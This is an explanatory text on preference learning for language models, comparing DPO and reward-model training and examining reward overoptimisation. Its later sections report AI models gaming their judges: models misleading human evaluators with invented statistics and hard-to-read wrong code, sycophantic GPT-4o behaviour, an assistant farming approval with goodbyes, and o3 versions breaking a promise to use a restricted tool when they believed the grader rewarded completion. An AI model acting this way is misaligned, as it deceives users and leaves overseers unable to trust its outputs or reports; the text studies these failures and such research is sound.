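*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) describes a less demanding option, based on a 2024 recipe by Lambert and colleagues. Before training, the policy writes one batch of responses, a judge labels them, and developers mix the resulting pairs with stored comparisons. They then train the policy offline. The new pairs are fresh only at the start of training, but the experiments by Tang and colleagues suggest that much of the benefit is available then, since offline training worked best on responses close to the starting model's own.

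Keeping some stored data can also let the policy learn from outputs it would never produce itself, such as a proof written by a person or a stronger model. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) points out that online methods can learn only from what the policy produces.

Yang and colleagues use a small network to set the mix of stored comparisons and new responses. The network calculates a weight between 0 and 1 for each stored comparison, based on how well the policy already fits it. With a weight of 0.8, the policy has a 20% chance of generating eight new responses to that prompt for the reward model to rank. If it does, the stored pair counts for 80% of the loss and a pair taken from the new responses counts for 20%. A poorly fitted comparison gets a lower weight, so it is more likely to trigger new responses, and those responses count for more.

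On Llama 3.1 8B, this method reached 43.2% on AlpacaEval 2, three points more than online DPO, while generating and scoring 58% as many fresh responses. When the researchers gave stored and fresh pairs equal weight, the score fell to 37.7%, below online DPO without stored data.

Developers' choices have tended to depend on their resources. Early open models such as Zephyr and Mixtral-Instruct used DPO, which Ivison and colleagues attribute to its ease of use. Xu and colleagues note that ChatGPT and Claude were trained with reward models and PPO. By early 2025, according to Swamy and colleagues, the developers of the most capable models almost always trained a reward model and used it to score fresh outputs. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 also relied on reinforcement learning with fresh outputs.

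## Why the same judgements give different results

In the Pythia experiments on Reddit summaries, online DPO beat offline DPO even though both used the same human comparisons. Swamy and colleagues find this puzzling because a reward model can't contain more information about people's preferences than the comparisons it learned from, and may well contain less. Generating new summaries adds no human judgements, because the reward model labels them. Anything online DPO learned about people's preferences must already have been in the comparisons, so offline DPO could have learned it too.

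### When both routes give the same policy

Swamy and colleagues proved that DPO and the reward-model route produce the same policy under three conditions. The reward model and the policy must be able to express the same set of scores, so that any reward the reward model can learn is also the implicit reward of some policy. Training must find the exact optimum at every stage. The language model must be able to represent the policy that minimises DPO's loss. The proof also assumes the Bradley-Terry model, but it holds for any number of comparisons, even if they cover only a narrow range of responses.

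Both routes minimise the same loss on the same comparisons, so if the same set of scores is available to both, they arrive at the same scores. The reward-model route then optimises a policy against those scores with a KL penalty. The best policy under that objective is the one whose implicit reward matches the scores, which is the policy DPO has already produced.

Suppose A and B are the only possible responses, 73% of people prefer A, β is 1, and the reference model is equally likely to give either. A reward model scores A one point higher than B, and the best policy for those scores chooses A 73% of the time. DPO makes A's log-ratio 1 higher than B's, so its policy also chooses A 73% of the time.

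The Pythia experiments nearly met the first condition, because the reward model was the same network as the policy with a single layer added. The gap still appeared, so something the theorem leaves out must explain it.

### Is judging easier to learn than writing?

Swamy and colleagues argue that for many tasks, a good judge is simpler than a good policy. In a maze, a judge only has to check that a path reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while a policy has to choose the right direction at every junction. A modest number of comparisons between whole paths could be enough to learn the judge's rule, but learning the right direction at every junction would take many more.

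If summaries are similar, training a reward model finds a fairly simple rule that fits the comparisons. Reinforcement learning then only has to search policies that are best under a simple rule, while DPO searches all policies, including many that fit the comparisons but are not best under any simple rule.

The reward model and the policy can express the same scores, but the reward model is arguably easier to learn because it only has to score a finished response. DPO's implicit reward is a sum over tokens, so the policy has to give each token a probability that reflects how well the response could turn out from that point on. Learning the implicit reward therefore amounts to learning to write. The argument also depends on neural networks learning simple rules from less data than complex ones, even when they are large enough to learn either. Much research supports this, but there is no agreed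 explanation for it.

Several other explanations fit the experiments less well. One is that offline DPO is bad at keeping the policy close to the reference model. But both versions in the Pythia experiments used the same penalty, and SimPO performs well on several benchmarks with no reference model. Another is that extra samples make the optimisation easier, but nearly tripling the prompts barely helped. A third is that reward models make better use of varied data, but a second round of training with a reward model still helped when all the comparisons came from one model's summaries.

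The hardest explanation to dismiss is that training on fresh outputs helps in itself. Swamy and colleagues object that nobody has identified a mechanism, and that one could in principle calculate the best policy from a reward model without sampling. But that calculation is infeasible for real text, and their objection doesn't explain why shuffling the same pairs and verdicts into a different order made the policy worse in an experiment at Google DeepMind.

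Reward models generalised better in an experiment comparing three ways of scoring summaries, all learned from the same data and starting model: an ordinary reward model, an implicit reward without a reference model, and DPO's implicit reward. The ordinary reward model predicted unseen comparisons best, and DPO's implicit reward did worst. When each was used to pick the best of a set of new summaries, the same ranking emerged as the set grew. This leaves open why the implicit rewards learned less from the same comparisons.

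### Testing the explanation

If judging summaries is simpler than writing them, a small reward model should be good enough. In the experiments, reward models much smaller than the policy did pick summaries about as well as ones of the same size, and larger ones were no better.

The explanation also predicts that online training will stop helping when judging is as hard as writing. In the first of two tests of this prediction, Swamy and colleagues shortened the task to two-word summaries, which leaves little to plan. GPT-4o wrote and judged the pairs. A round of online DPO improved the win rate by only about one percentage point.

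The second test replaced human preferences with ROUGE-L, a measure that roughly counts how many words of a summary appear, in the same order, in a reference summary written by a person. A judge would need the reference summary for every post, and a policy that had it could copy it. Online DPO did not improve the scores. Another pass of offline DPO raised them slightly, so they had not reached their ceiling.

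Both results match the prediction, but the ROUGE-L test is weaker evidence than it seems. The exact words of a reference summary are hard to predict from a post, so the reward model may simply have learned ROUGE-L badly, and an inaccurate reward model would not help under any theory.

With unlimited comparisons, online training should lose its advantage, because the data would determine every detail of the policy directly. This further prediction is untested. In the experiments, the advantage stayed at 10 to 12 points whether the researchers used all the comparisons or only a fraction of them. They take this to mean that summarisation would need far more comparisons than the dataset contains.

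### Implicit rewards and surface wording

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, offer a different reason why implicit rewards generalise badly. They first argue that a model can learn to judge responses without learning to write good ones. An implicit reward depends on how much more likely a response is under the policy than under the reference model, so it can be high for a response that the policy will almost never produce. With β = 0.1, a correct answer earns an implicit reward of 1 once it is about 22,000 times more likely than it was under the reference model. If its probability started at 10^-20, it is still only about 2 × 10^-16.

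One experiment compared implicit and ordinary reward models on Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but finding one is hard in general unless P = NP. The researchers trained Pythia 1B on pairs of routes, one correct and one incorrect. On new networks, the implicit reward model identified the correct route 99.3% of the time, compared with 98.0% for the ordinary one. Yet the policy behind the implicit reward generated no correct cycles, even for the networks it had trained on.

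According to Razin and colleagues, the problem is that implicit rewards depend too much on a response's exact words. An ordinary reward model scores a response from the network's final internal state, or hidden representation, which captures much of the response's meaning. When training raises the score of one response, it tends to raise the scores of others with similar representations, whatever their wording. An implicit reward instead depends on the probabilities of particular tokens. Raising it for one response can leave a paraphrase's reward unchanged, or even lower it, because the two responses compete for probability.

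Suppose each response is one word, and its hidden representation is a single number for agreement: 1 for "Agreed", −1 for "Wrong", 0.9 for "Sure" and −0.9 for "Nope". Training an ordinary reward model to prefer "Agreed" to "Wrong" gives agreement a positive weight, so "Sure" also scores higher than "Nope". A language model has separate parameters for each word in its output layer. If training changes only that layer, it adjusts the parameters for "Agreed" and "Wrong" but not those for "Sure" and "Nope", so the implicit reward does not favour either of those two. Razin and colleagues proved that in this simplified setting, an implicit reward stays at 50% accuracy on words that were not in the training data.

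With longer responses, implicit rewards can do worse than chance. The researchers wrote four responses that agreed with a statement and four that disagreed, and trained four language models to prefer agreement. Ordinary reward models and implicit rewards were both perfectly accurate on the original wording. On paraphrases, ordinary reward models were still perfect, but implicit rewards had an accuracy of about 0.02. Training them to favour the agreeing sentences had lowered the scores of other sentences with the same meaning.

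The effect was smaller on realistic data. Razin and colleagues trained both kinds of scoring on six language models with 1 billion to 8 billion parameters, using either general chat data (UltraFeedback) or maths problems (RewardMATH). For the chat models, they tested changes of wording by having GPT-4.1 paraphrase the responses or translate them into French or Spanish, and changes of subject with maths and code. The maths models faced a different set of maths problems as the change of wording, and chat and code as the change of subject. The figures below are average accuracies, where 0.5 is chance:

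| Training data | Test | Ordinary reward model | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Same kind of data | 0.752 | 0.646 |
| Chat | New wording | 0.665 | 0.602 |
| Chat | New subject | 0.621 | 0.720 |
| Maths | Same kind of data | 0.971 | 0.972 |
| Maths | New wording | 0.988 | 0.515 |
| Maths | New subject | 0.505 | 0.517 |

Ordinary reward models were more accurate on new wording and, for chat, on new examples of the same kind. But implicit rewards trained on chat were ten points more accurate on maths and code. Their reliance on surface wording can't explain that result, and Razin and colleagues leave the cause open. The result is also a reason not to assume that ordinary reward models are more accurate everywhere.

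### Where the two accounts conflict

The two groups agree that implicit rewards are usually worse than ordinary reward models at ranking unseen responses of a familiar kind, but they disagree about why. Swamy and colleagues attribute it to the difficulty of learning to write. Razin and colleagues reject this because the implicit reward in their experiment scored answers accurately even though the policy could not write a correct one. They accept that the difference in difficulty between writing and judging might still help explain why the final policies differ in quality, but they suggest reliance on surface wording as another possible cause.

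The Hamiltonian test counts against the first account, but not decisively. The proof shows only that an implicit reward can judge without a capable policy, not how many comparisons it needs to learn to do so. The task may also suit implicit rewards unusually well. Every response listed all the points in some order, so the model only had to check that each step followed a real connection, which a sum over tokens can do easily. By contrast, a model cannot check one step at a time whether a summary leaves out the main point.

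The ROUGE-L result fits both accounts. ROUGE-L rewards exact words, so a score that relies on exact words is at no disadvantage, and there is less reason to expect a separate reward model to help. The two-word summaries fit the first account better. Under the second, wording should still matter because two different phrases can mean the same thing, yet the advantage of online training almost vanished. An experiment that varied wording and writing difficulty separately, and compared the final policies, could distinguish the two accounts better than either paper does.

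### When a model can't express the truth

The equivalence theorem assumes that the policy and the reward model are equally flexible. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2026) analyses what happens when one or both are too limited. It assumes unlimited comparisons and perfect optimisation, and scores each policy by its true reward minus the KL penalty.

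| Can the reward model express the true reward? | Can the language model express the best policy? | Which route does better? |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Neither: both find the best policy |
| Yes | No | The reward-model route, or a tie |
| No | Yes | DPO, or a tie |
| No | No | Either, but a tie if both can express the same scores |

An example with three responses shows how training through a reward model can work better. Responses A and B each have a true reward of 1, and C has a true reward of 0. The reference model gives each response a probability of one third. The language model is constrained to give C a log-probability halfway between those of A and B.

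DPO leaves the policy where it started, with C making up a third of its responses. Comparisons of A with C push A above C, but because C is always between A and B, they also push B below C. Comparisons of B with C have an equal and opposite effect, and comparisons of A with B favour neither.

With an accurate reward model, reinforcement learning can do better than DPO by making B unlikely. A policy that gives A 86.7%, C 11.7% and B 1.6% satisfies the limit on the language model. Its average reward is 0.88, and the KL penalty with β = 0.1 subtracts about 0.07. That leaves 0.82, compared with 0.67 for the DPO policy. Shi and colleagues proved that online DPO, which trains on fresh outputs, settles on the same even split, even with a sampling scheme designed to bring it closer to reinforcement learning.

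Putting the same limit on the reward model reverses the result. If C's score must be halfway between the scores of A and B, the comparisons cancel out and all three responses get the same score. Reinforcement learning then does not move the policy away from the reference model. DPO with a flexible policy learns from the same comparisons to avoid C.

If the policy and the reward model are limited in the same way, offline DPO and training through a reward model perform equally well. Online DPO can then outperform both, because it focuses on the responses the policy currently gives. If their limits differ, the result depends on whether the policy or the reward model learns more accurate scores.

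Shi and colleagues tested these cases with GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters), using an existing harmlessness model as the true reward. They limited the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its last few. Reinforcement learning did better than online DPO when only the policy was limited, and worse when only the reward model was. It also did worse when both were limited, probably because the reward model was especially weak.

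It is harder to say which case describes a large commercial model. Shi and colleagues expect the policy to reach its limits before the reward model does, since it has to learn something more complicated. That would favour using a reward model and help explain why small ones can be good enough. In 2022, OpenAI used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to train a policy with 175 billion. But a reward model that small could also be weaker than the policy, in which case DPO might have the advantage.

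### How many comparisons each route needs

With limited comparisons, the two routes can give different results even when both models are flexible enough. Shi and colleagues construct a task in which a response has two tokens and the first is described by d numbers, called features. Only k of these features affect the first token's own reward, so a reward model can be trained to find a rule that uses few features. DPO can't do the same, because the probability it gives the first token must also reflect the expected reward from the second, which in this task depends on many more features.

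Their bounds concern the average squared error in the predicted difference between two responses' rewards. Leaving out constant factors, with n comparisons they are

DPO: d / n

reward model: k × log(d) / n

With 1,000 features, 10 of them relevant, and 10,000 comparisons, the bound is 1,000 / 10,000 = 0.1 for DPO and 10 × 6.9 / 10,000 = 0.0069 for the reward model. On these figures, the reward model is about 14 times more accurate. DPO would need about 145,000 comparisons to bring its bound down to 0.0069.

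This overstates the practical difference. The reward model's bound applies to a method that finds the best-fitting set of 10 features, and there are about 2.6 × 10^23 possible sets. A method that computers can run efficiently has a bound of √(k × log(d) / n), which is 0.083 here, hardly better than DPO's 0.1. The theory also doesn't show that DPO must do as badly as 0.1 here, because the proof that no method can beat d / n for DPO requires roughly d² comparisons, or about a million. With that many, DPO's bound is 0.001, lower than the efficient reward-model method's 0.0083, but these are upper bounds without their constants, so they don't show that the reward model would do worse.

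Razin and colleagues object that the result depends on unusual models and a fitting method tailored to the task. The theory shows that a reward model can need far fewer comparisons, but not that ordinary training achieves this. The GPT-2 experiments give some direct support. With 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons of which response was better or safer, ordinary reward models predicted preferences better than DPO's implicit reward did, especially when comparisons were scarce.

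### Judgements that no single score can express

All of these accounts assume that each response has one true score. Pooled judgements can violate this assumption even when every person is consistent. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with three groups of people and three responses, A, B and C. One group prefers B to A, another prefers A to C, and the last prefers C to B. Each group is indifferent about the other pairs and chooses at random.

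Suppose the groups make up 30%, 35% and 35% of the population. B then beats A 65% of the time, counting the 30% who prefer it and half of the remaining 70%. A beats C 67.5% of the time, and C beats B equally often. The pooled preferences form a circle even though no individual's do, and no set of scores can reproduce that circle.

A Bradley-Terry reward model fitted to equal numbers of each comparison gives scores of about 0.03 for A, 0 for C and −0.03 for B. Training can magnify these tiny differences. With β = 0.1 and a reference model that gives each response equally often, the best policy gives A 45% of the time, C 32% and B 23%. With β = 0.001, the value Anthropic used in 2022, it gives A practically every time, although people prefer B to A 65% of the time. A small change in the population could give B the highest score instead. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) makes the general point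 that when no response beats all the others, the one with the highest average win rate represents people's preferences poorly.

Nash learning from human feedback replaces the reward model with a preference model. This takes two responses to a prompt and predicts how likely a randomly chosen person is to prefer the first. It doesn't have to derive that prediction from two separate scores, so it can represent a circle. Training then looks for a policy that no other policy can beat:

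maximise over policies, the lowest win rate against any rival policy

This is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in a game where neither player can gain by switching. Because the game is symmetrical, the equilibrium policy wins at least half the time against any rival. In the example it gives A and B 35% each and C 30%. A, B and C each win exactly half the time against this mixture, so a rival gains nothing by favouring one of them. A small change in the sizes of the groups changes the mixture only slightly.

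Munos and colleagues propose a training method in which the current policy writes one response and a blend of the current policy and the starting model writes another. The reward for the first response is its predicted chance of being preferred to the second, minus the usual KL penalty. They proved that an idealised version of the method converges to the equilibrium of the game with that penalty included.

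Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) showed in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a single policy can play against itself. It produces several outputs, a judge compares them in pairs, and each output's reward is the share of the others that it beats. On simulated control tasks with circular preferences built in, this method found the right mixture, whereas training with a reward model always produced a policy that did only one thing. These tasks don't show how often circular preferences matter in conversations with a chat assistant.

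A preference model also removes one distortion that the choice of stored outputs can cause. In the example with three groups, A's score rises if the dataset mostly compares it with C, which it usually beats, and falls if the dataset mostly compares it with B. The predicted chance that A beats B does not depend on how often the dataset compares A with C. But a preference model still has to generalise from a limited number of comparisons, and as *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) notes, Nash learning treats it as fixed while the policy changes. The policy can therefore move towards responses that the preference model judges inaccurately, just as it can with a reward model.

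Nash learning doesn't guarantee each group a share of the responses either. It mixes responses when majority preferences form a cycle, but *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) explains that if one response beats every other by majority vote, the corresponding voting rule gives it all the probability. If 51% of people prefer A to B and those are the only options, the equilibrium without a KL penalty is to answer A every time.

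## How training exploits a judge's errors

Training makes the responses that a judge overrates more common. If a judge gives invented references as much credit as real ones, a policy that sometimes invents references will get good scores when it does, and each update will make it invent them more often. Overoptimisation is the stage at which the judge's scores keep rising but the true quality of the responses falls.

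When a reward model does the judging, its error has two parts:

reward model's score − true quality = (reward model's score − people's verdict) + (people's verdict − true quality)

Suppose an answer deserves a score of 2. People would give it a 3 because they miss a false claim, and the reward model gives it a 5 because the answer is also long. Of the 3 points of error, 1 comes from people and 2 come from the reward model. Asking people directly would remove only the reward model's 2 points.

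### How quality peaks and then falls

Measuring true quality throughout training takes many human judgements, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They treated its scores as true quality. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then trained a policy on a smaller model's scores and checked the results with the gold model.

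The score from the smaller reward model kept rising. The gold score rose at first and later fell, following the curve

true quality = d × (α − β × log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the starting one. The constant α reflects how much quality the policy gains as it moves away from its starting point, and β how quickly those gains shrink and reverse. The starting policy has a quality of 0, and one unit is a standard deviation of the gold scores. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, round numbers chosen for illustration, the curve gives these values:

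| KL divergence | d | True quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.45 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 1.79 |
| 64 | 8 | 1.35 |
| 144 | 12 | 0.07 |
| 225 | 15 | −1.25 |

Quality peaks when d = e^(α/β − 1), which is about 4.5 here. Once the KL divergence reaches 7.4 times its value at the peak, the improvement is gone, and further training makes the policy worse than it was at the start. A developer who watches only the smaller reward model's score sees steady progress throughout.

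Gao and colleagues distinguish two causes. The first is random error in the scores. If this error varies as much as true quality does, a response that scores 2 points above average can be expected to be only 1 point better, because high scores partly reflect luck. Random error makes the real gains smaller than the measured ones but doesn't turn them into losses. The decline comes mainly from the second cause, which is responses unlike those the reward model learned from. If longer answers were always better in its training data, for example, it may keep rewarding length well past the point where extra length helps.

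In an example from the same study, the researchers sampled many answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" and kept the one a small reward model scored highest. The best of 10 was "A sponge". The best of 100 described a tornado. The small model's score rose from 0.23 to 0.90, while the gold score fell from 0.48 to −0.34. The best of 30,000 was about a pothole, and the gold model scored it above the sponge. So even the gold model makes mistakes that a person would spot, and the experiment could not count them because the researchers treated the gold scores as the truth.

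### Remedies for an inaccurate reward model

The KL penalty, the usual safeguard, did little here. Policies trained with and without it had the same true quality at any given KL divergence. The penalty only made training settle at an earlier point on the same curve of quality against divergence, much as stopping early would, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

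Larger reward models helped more, with almost the same α as small ones but a lower β. In the illustration, cutting β from 0.4 to 0.36 raises the peak from 1.79 to 2.13. More comparisons also helped once there were about 2,000. With fewer, the reward models were hardly better than chance. Training on 8,000 different comparisons gave clearly better results than training on 2,000, but training four times on the same 2,000 made no difference.

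The return on extra comparisons shrinks quickly, however. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a limit on the improvement in true quality that grows roughly as

√(the smaller of log M and K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence the developer allows. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log M) only from 2.5 to 3.6. In experiments with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, the peak quality followed √(log M) closely, although log M fitted almost as well.

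The formula also suggests that K should grow in step with log M as training continues, so ten times as many comparisons would justify training for about 2.3 more units of KL divergence. Aouad and colleagues tested this rule by selecting or reweighting responses from a fixed policy, so it is still unclear how well it works when the policy itself is trained.

Labelling fresh outputs addresses the problem more directly, because it trains the reward model on the kind of responses it now has to score. Gao and colleagues calculated the benefit but didn't test it. If the developer retrains the reward model k times at equal distances, and α and β stay the same, the final quality rises by β × d × log k. In the illustration, a single run to d = 12 ends with a quality of 0.07, while two runs of 6 each, with new labels in between, end with 3.4. That estimate is probably far too optimistic, since it assumes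 that the second run is as productive as the first. But Anthropic's 2022 experiment also found a benefit, as crowdworkers preferred the policy whose reward model had learned from newer responses.

Another remedy is an ensemble, a set of reward models trained separately. The policy might receive the lowest of their scores, so if three models score a response 2.0, 1.8 and −0.5, the policy's reward is −0.5. A bad response then scores well only if every model overrates it. Aouad and colleagues cite work from 2023 in which ensembles reduced overoptimisation. In the title of one of those papers, Eisenstein and colleagues state that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". Models trained on the same comparisons can easily share mistakes, and taking the lowest score doesn't help with those.

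### Reusing old comparisons

Fresh labels are expensive, so Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, looked for a way to update the reward model with the old ones. When a reward model can't match people's judgements everywhere, ordinary training minimises its average error on the original policy's responses, which can leave larger errors on other responses. Collecting more comparisons of the original policy's responses doesn't fix those errors, however many are collected.

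Their method retrains the reward model partway through, giving more weight to the comparisons that matter most to the current policy:

weight = (current policy's probability of the chosen response / original policy's) × (the same ratio for the rejected response)

If the current policy is three times as likely as the original to write the chosen response and twice as likely to write the rejected one, the comparison gets a weight of 6. The KL penalty then measures distance from the current policy instead of the original, since the new reward model should be most accurate near the current policy.

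A gold model again supplied the comparisons and served as the final judge. On Reddit summaries, Pythia 1B beat the reference summaries 62.9% of the time after ordinary PPO and 73.6% after three stages of the corrected method. Qwen 2.5 1.5B's win rate rose from 80.5% to 89.6%. The gains on a chatbot task were smaller, about three or four points. When GPT-4.1 nano supplied the comparisons and judged the summaries, the win rate rose from 57.0% to 70.4%.

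The reweighting probably doesn't account for most of the improvement. In a separate set of runs, PPO won 59.6% of the time. Moving the reference point for the KL penalty, with no change to the reward model, raised this to 67.5%. The full method reached 68.6% with two stages and 71.7% with three. The raw weights also vary so much that Ackermann and colleagues raise them to the power of 0.001, which turns a weight of 6 into 1.002. A pair that has become e^100 times more likely then counts only about 10% more.

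Reweighting also can't teach the reward model about faults that don't appear in any of the stored comparisons, such as the invented steps in the router example.

### Overoptimisation without a reward model

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, yet its policies follow a similar curve. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models of three sizes to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and SLiC, each at seven strengths of the KL penalty. The SLiC loss stops widening the margin between two responses once it is large enough. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

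For all three losses, the win rate rose and then fell as the policy moved further from the reference model. With a weak penalty, most policies peaked after seeing only a quarter of the comparisons. Gao and colleagues' formula fitted the results well, but a quadratic in d fitted them about as well, so the rise and fall is better established than the exact shape of the curve. The smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, deteriorated almost immediately. The win rate fell least with IPO, which showed little or no decline at 6.9 billion parameters.

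The usual training statistics didn't reveal the decline. Among models of the same size, neither the loss nor the implicit reward's accuracy on comparisons predicted which policy would write the best summaries. DPO is well known to favour long outputs, but penalizing length didn't prevent the decline.

Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to comparisons that only loosely constrain the policy. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, which are equally likely under the reference model. One person prefers A to B, another prefers B to A, and nobody judges C. DPO's loss is lowest whenever the policy makes A and B equally likely. It is therefore just as low for a sensible policy that gives A and B 49% each and C 2% as for one that gives A and B 1% each and C 98%.

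With real text, almost every possible response is unjudged, like C. In a small test with a single comparison, all three losses moved substantial probability to sequences not in the data. Likelihood displacement is one way this can happen. Because the implicit reward relies on exact wording, it has little basis for telling good unjudged responses from bad ones.

A reward model trained on the same two verdicts would contain no more information about C. But reinforcement learning would then sample responses from the policy, and the KL penalty would apply to all of them, including C. Training would push the policy towards C only if the reward model happened to score it highly. In offline DPO, the policy can drift towards C without any score for C, and training draws no samples from the policy that would reveal the drift.

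### Outputs that persuade people

The judges discussed so far have been models. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training also leads to outputs that fool people. They trained one model with 7 billion parameters to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs, then asked people to judge whether the outputs were correct. The human judges had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program, and earned more for judging correctly.

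The question-answering model was trained with one of two reward models. One had been trained on general votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two models' responses, and the other on people's judgements of arguments about the passages. For programming, the reward depended on passing the two easiest tests for each problem. This imitates the judges in a pilot study, who typically checked a program with two or three simple tests.

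| Task and reward | Change in how often people approved | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases, so nearly all of the extra approval was unearned. The judges did put in effort, using their full three minutes on the questions and spending slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the untrained model's.

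The trained model argued for wrong answers more consistently than the untrained model and invented more plausible evidence, including statistics. Its wrong programs were harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so the judges had to rely on their own tests. In one case, its program passed every test the judge wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the judge's first test.

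The experiment shows that tricks learned from an imitation of human judgement also work on real people. It doesn't measure the effect of training directly on people's verdicts, because people didn't supply the rewards during training. Such training would reward the same tricks, however. As a check, Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness. Those models became more accurate and their wrong outputs fooled people far less often, so the problem came from the reward rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

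### Approval from users

Users often judge a response by whether they like it, so their approval is a risky reward even when they have the facts right. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

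OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It called this an early assessment and published no separate tests of each change, so it is unclear how much the ratings contributed.

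OpenAI's checks before release relied partly on the same kind of approval. In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new model, but a trial that measures approval can't show that a model has become too eager for it. Automated tests also looked good, though none of those used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, and the company released it anyway because of the positive signals from users.

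Meta's experiment with heart reactions is more informative because Han and colleagues varied only the weight on approval. They trained three versions of an assistant with rewards for helpfulness and safety, and gave the reward model that predicted hearts a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Each version then answered at least a million prompts from real users.

| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts from users | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
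|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The extra goodbyes arose because people tend to give hearts at the end of a conversation. Messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have received one. At the highest weight, the assistant sometimes said goodbye at every turn to a user who was typing gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version without them. The reward model was also poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones, and it sometimes penalised appropriate refusals.

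The reward model was still right about its target, because users did give more hearts. Most of the harm arose because a response can get a heart without being useful, and a policy trained directly on the hearts would have had the same incentive. Meta limited the damage by choosing a lower weight. The researchers also suggest rewarding predicted hearts only when a response scores well for helpfulness, which might allow a goodbye at the end of a conversation but not in the middle.

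### Policies that learn what the grader wants

A policy can learn to say "bye" without any notion of who is judging it. A more capable policy might learn a more general strategy of working out what its grader rewards and doing that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because a policy that follows its grader behaves identically to one that follows its developers as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

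Researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI therefore changed what a model believed about its grader. They trained two copies of the model on invented articles and textbooks. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one way of writing a loop and the developers preferred another. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. If the model follows the grader, each copy should write loops in the style its documents attribute to the grader. The difference in how often the two copies use a given style measures how far the model sides with the grader over the developers. Putting the same claims in a prompt would be less reliable, because a model may disbelieve the claims or recognise the test.

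They applied this method to successive versions of OpenAI's o3, saved during a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the later versions sided more with the grader. The results changed little when the documents set the developers against the users or a fictional EU regulation, so o3 hadn't simply become more obedient to authority in general.

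Another test gave the model a reason to be dishonest. It had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then found that it couldn't complete its task without the tool. The accompanying paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), reports how often it broke the promise:

| Version of o3 | Documents say the grader rewards completing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
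|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version looked very honest or very dishonest depending on what it believed about its grader. A developer who tested it only when it believed that graders reward honesty would see it break promises 9% of the time and might conclude that training had worked.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues also applied it to models with known aims. A version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on tests favoured the grader by 86 points on one coding style, compared with 33 for the ordinary version. Models trained to please users, developers or graders each favoured the intended party on short coding tasks.

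These results don't describe the released o3, which had safety training, and the trend was stronger on some tasks than on others. The experiment also didn't compare human judges with reward models. But the late version had learned to find out what the grader rewards and supply it, and this strategy doesn't depend on the grader being a model. More training may not remove it. If a policy correctly predicts that its grader now rewards honesty, it will behave honestly and get full reward, leaving training nothing to correct.

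### What changes without a reward model

Taking the reward model away has different effects in the two direct routes:

| Source of error | Direct human reward | Offline direct preference method |
|---|---|---|
| A reward model misjudges unfamiliar responses | Gone | Gone, but the implicit reward makes similar errors |
| People approve of persuasive mistakes | Still there | Still there, in the stored comparisons |
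| The signal measures something other than quality | Still there | Still there |
| The policy finds new ways to please the judge | Still possible | Harder, because nobody judges its new outputs |

Only direct human reward fully removes the errors that a reward model adds, because a person looks at each output that gets a reward. It would probably have stopped the tornado answer, which any reader can see is wrong. It would help much less with a fabricated statistic that a reader has three minutes to check. It also doesn't fix mistakes in how developers turn behaviour into numbers, such as the ones that Cursor's Composer exploited.

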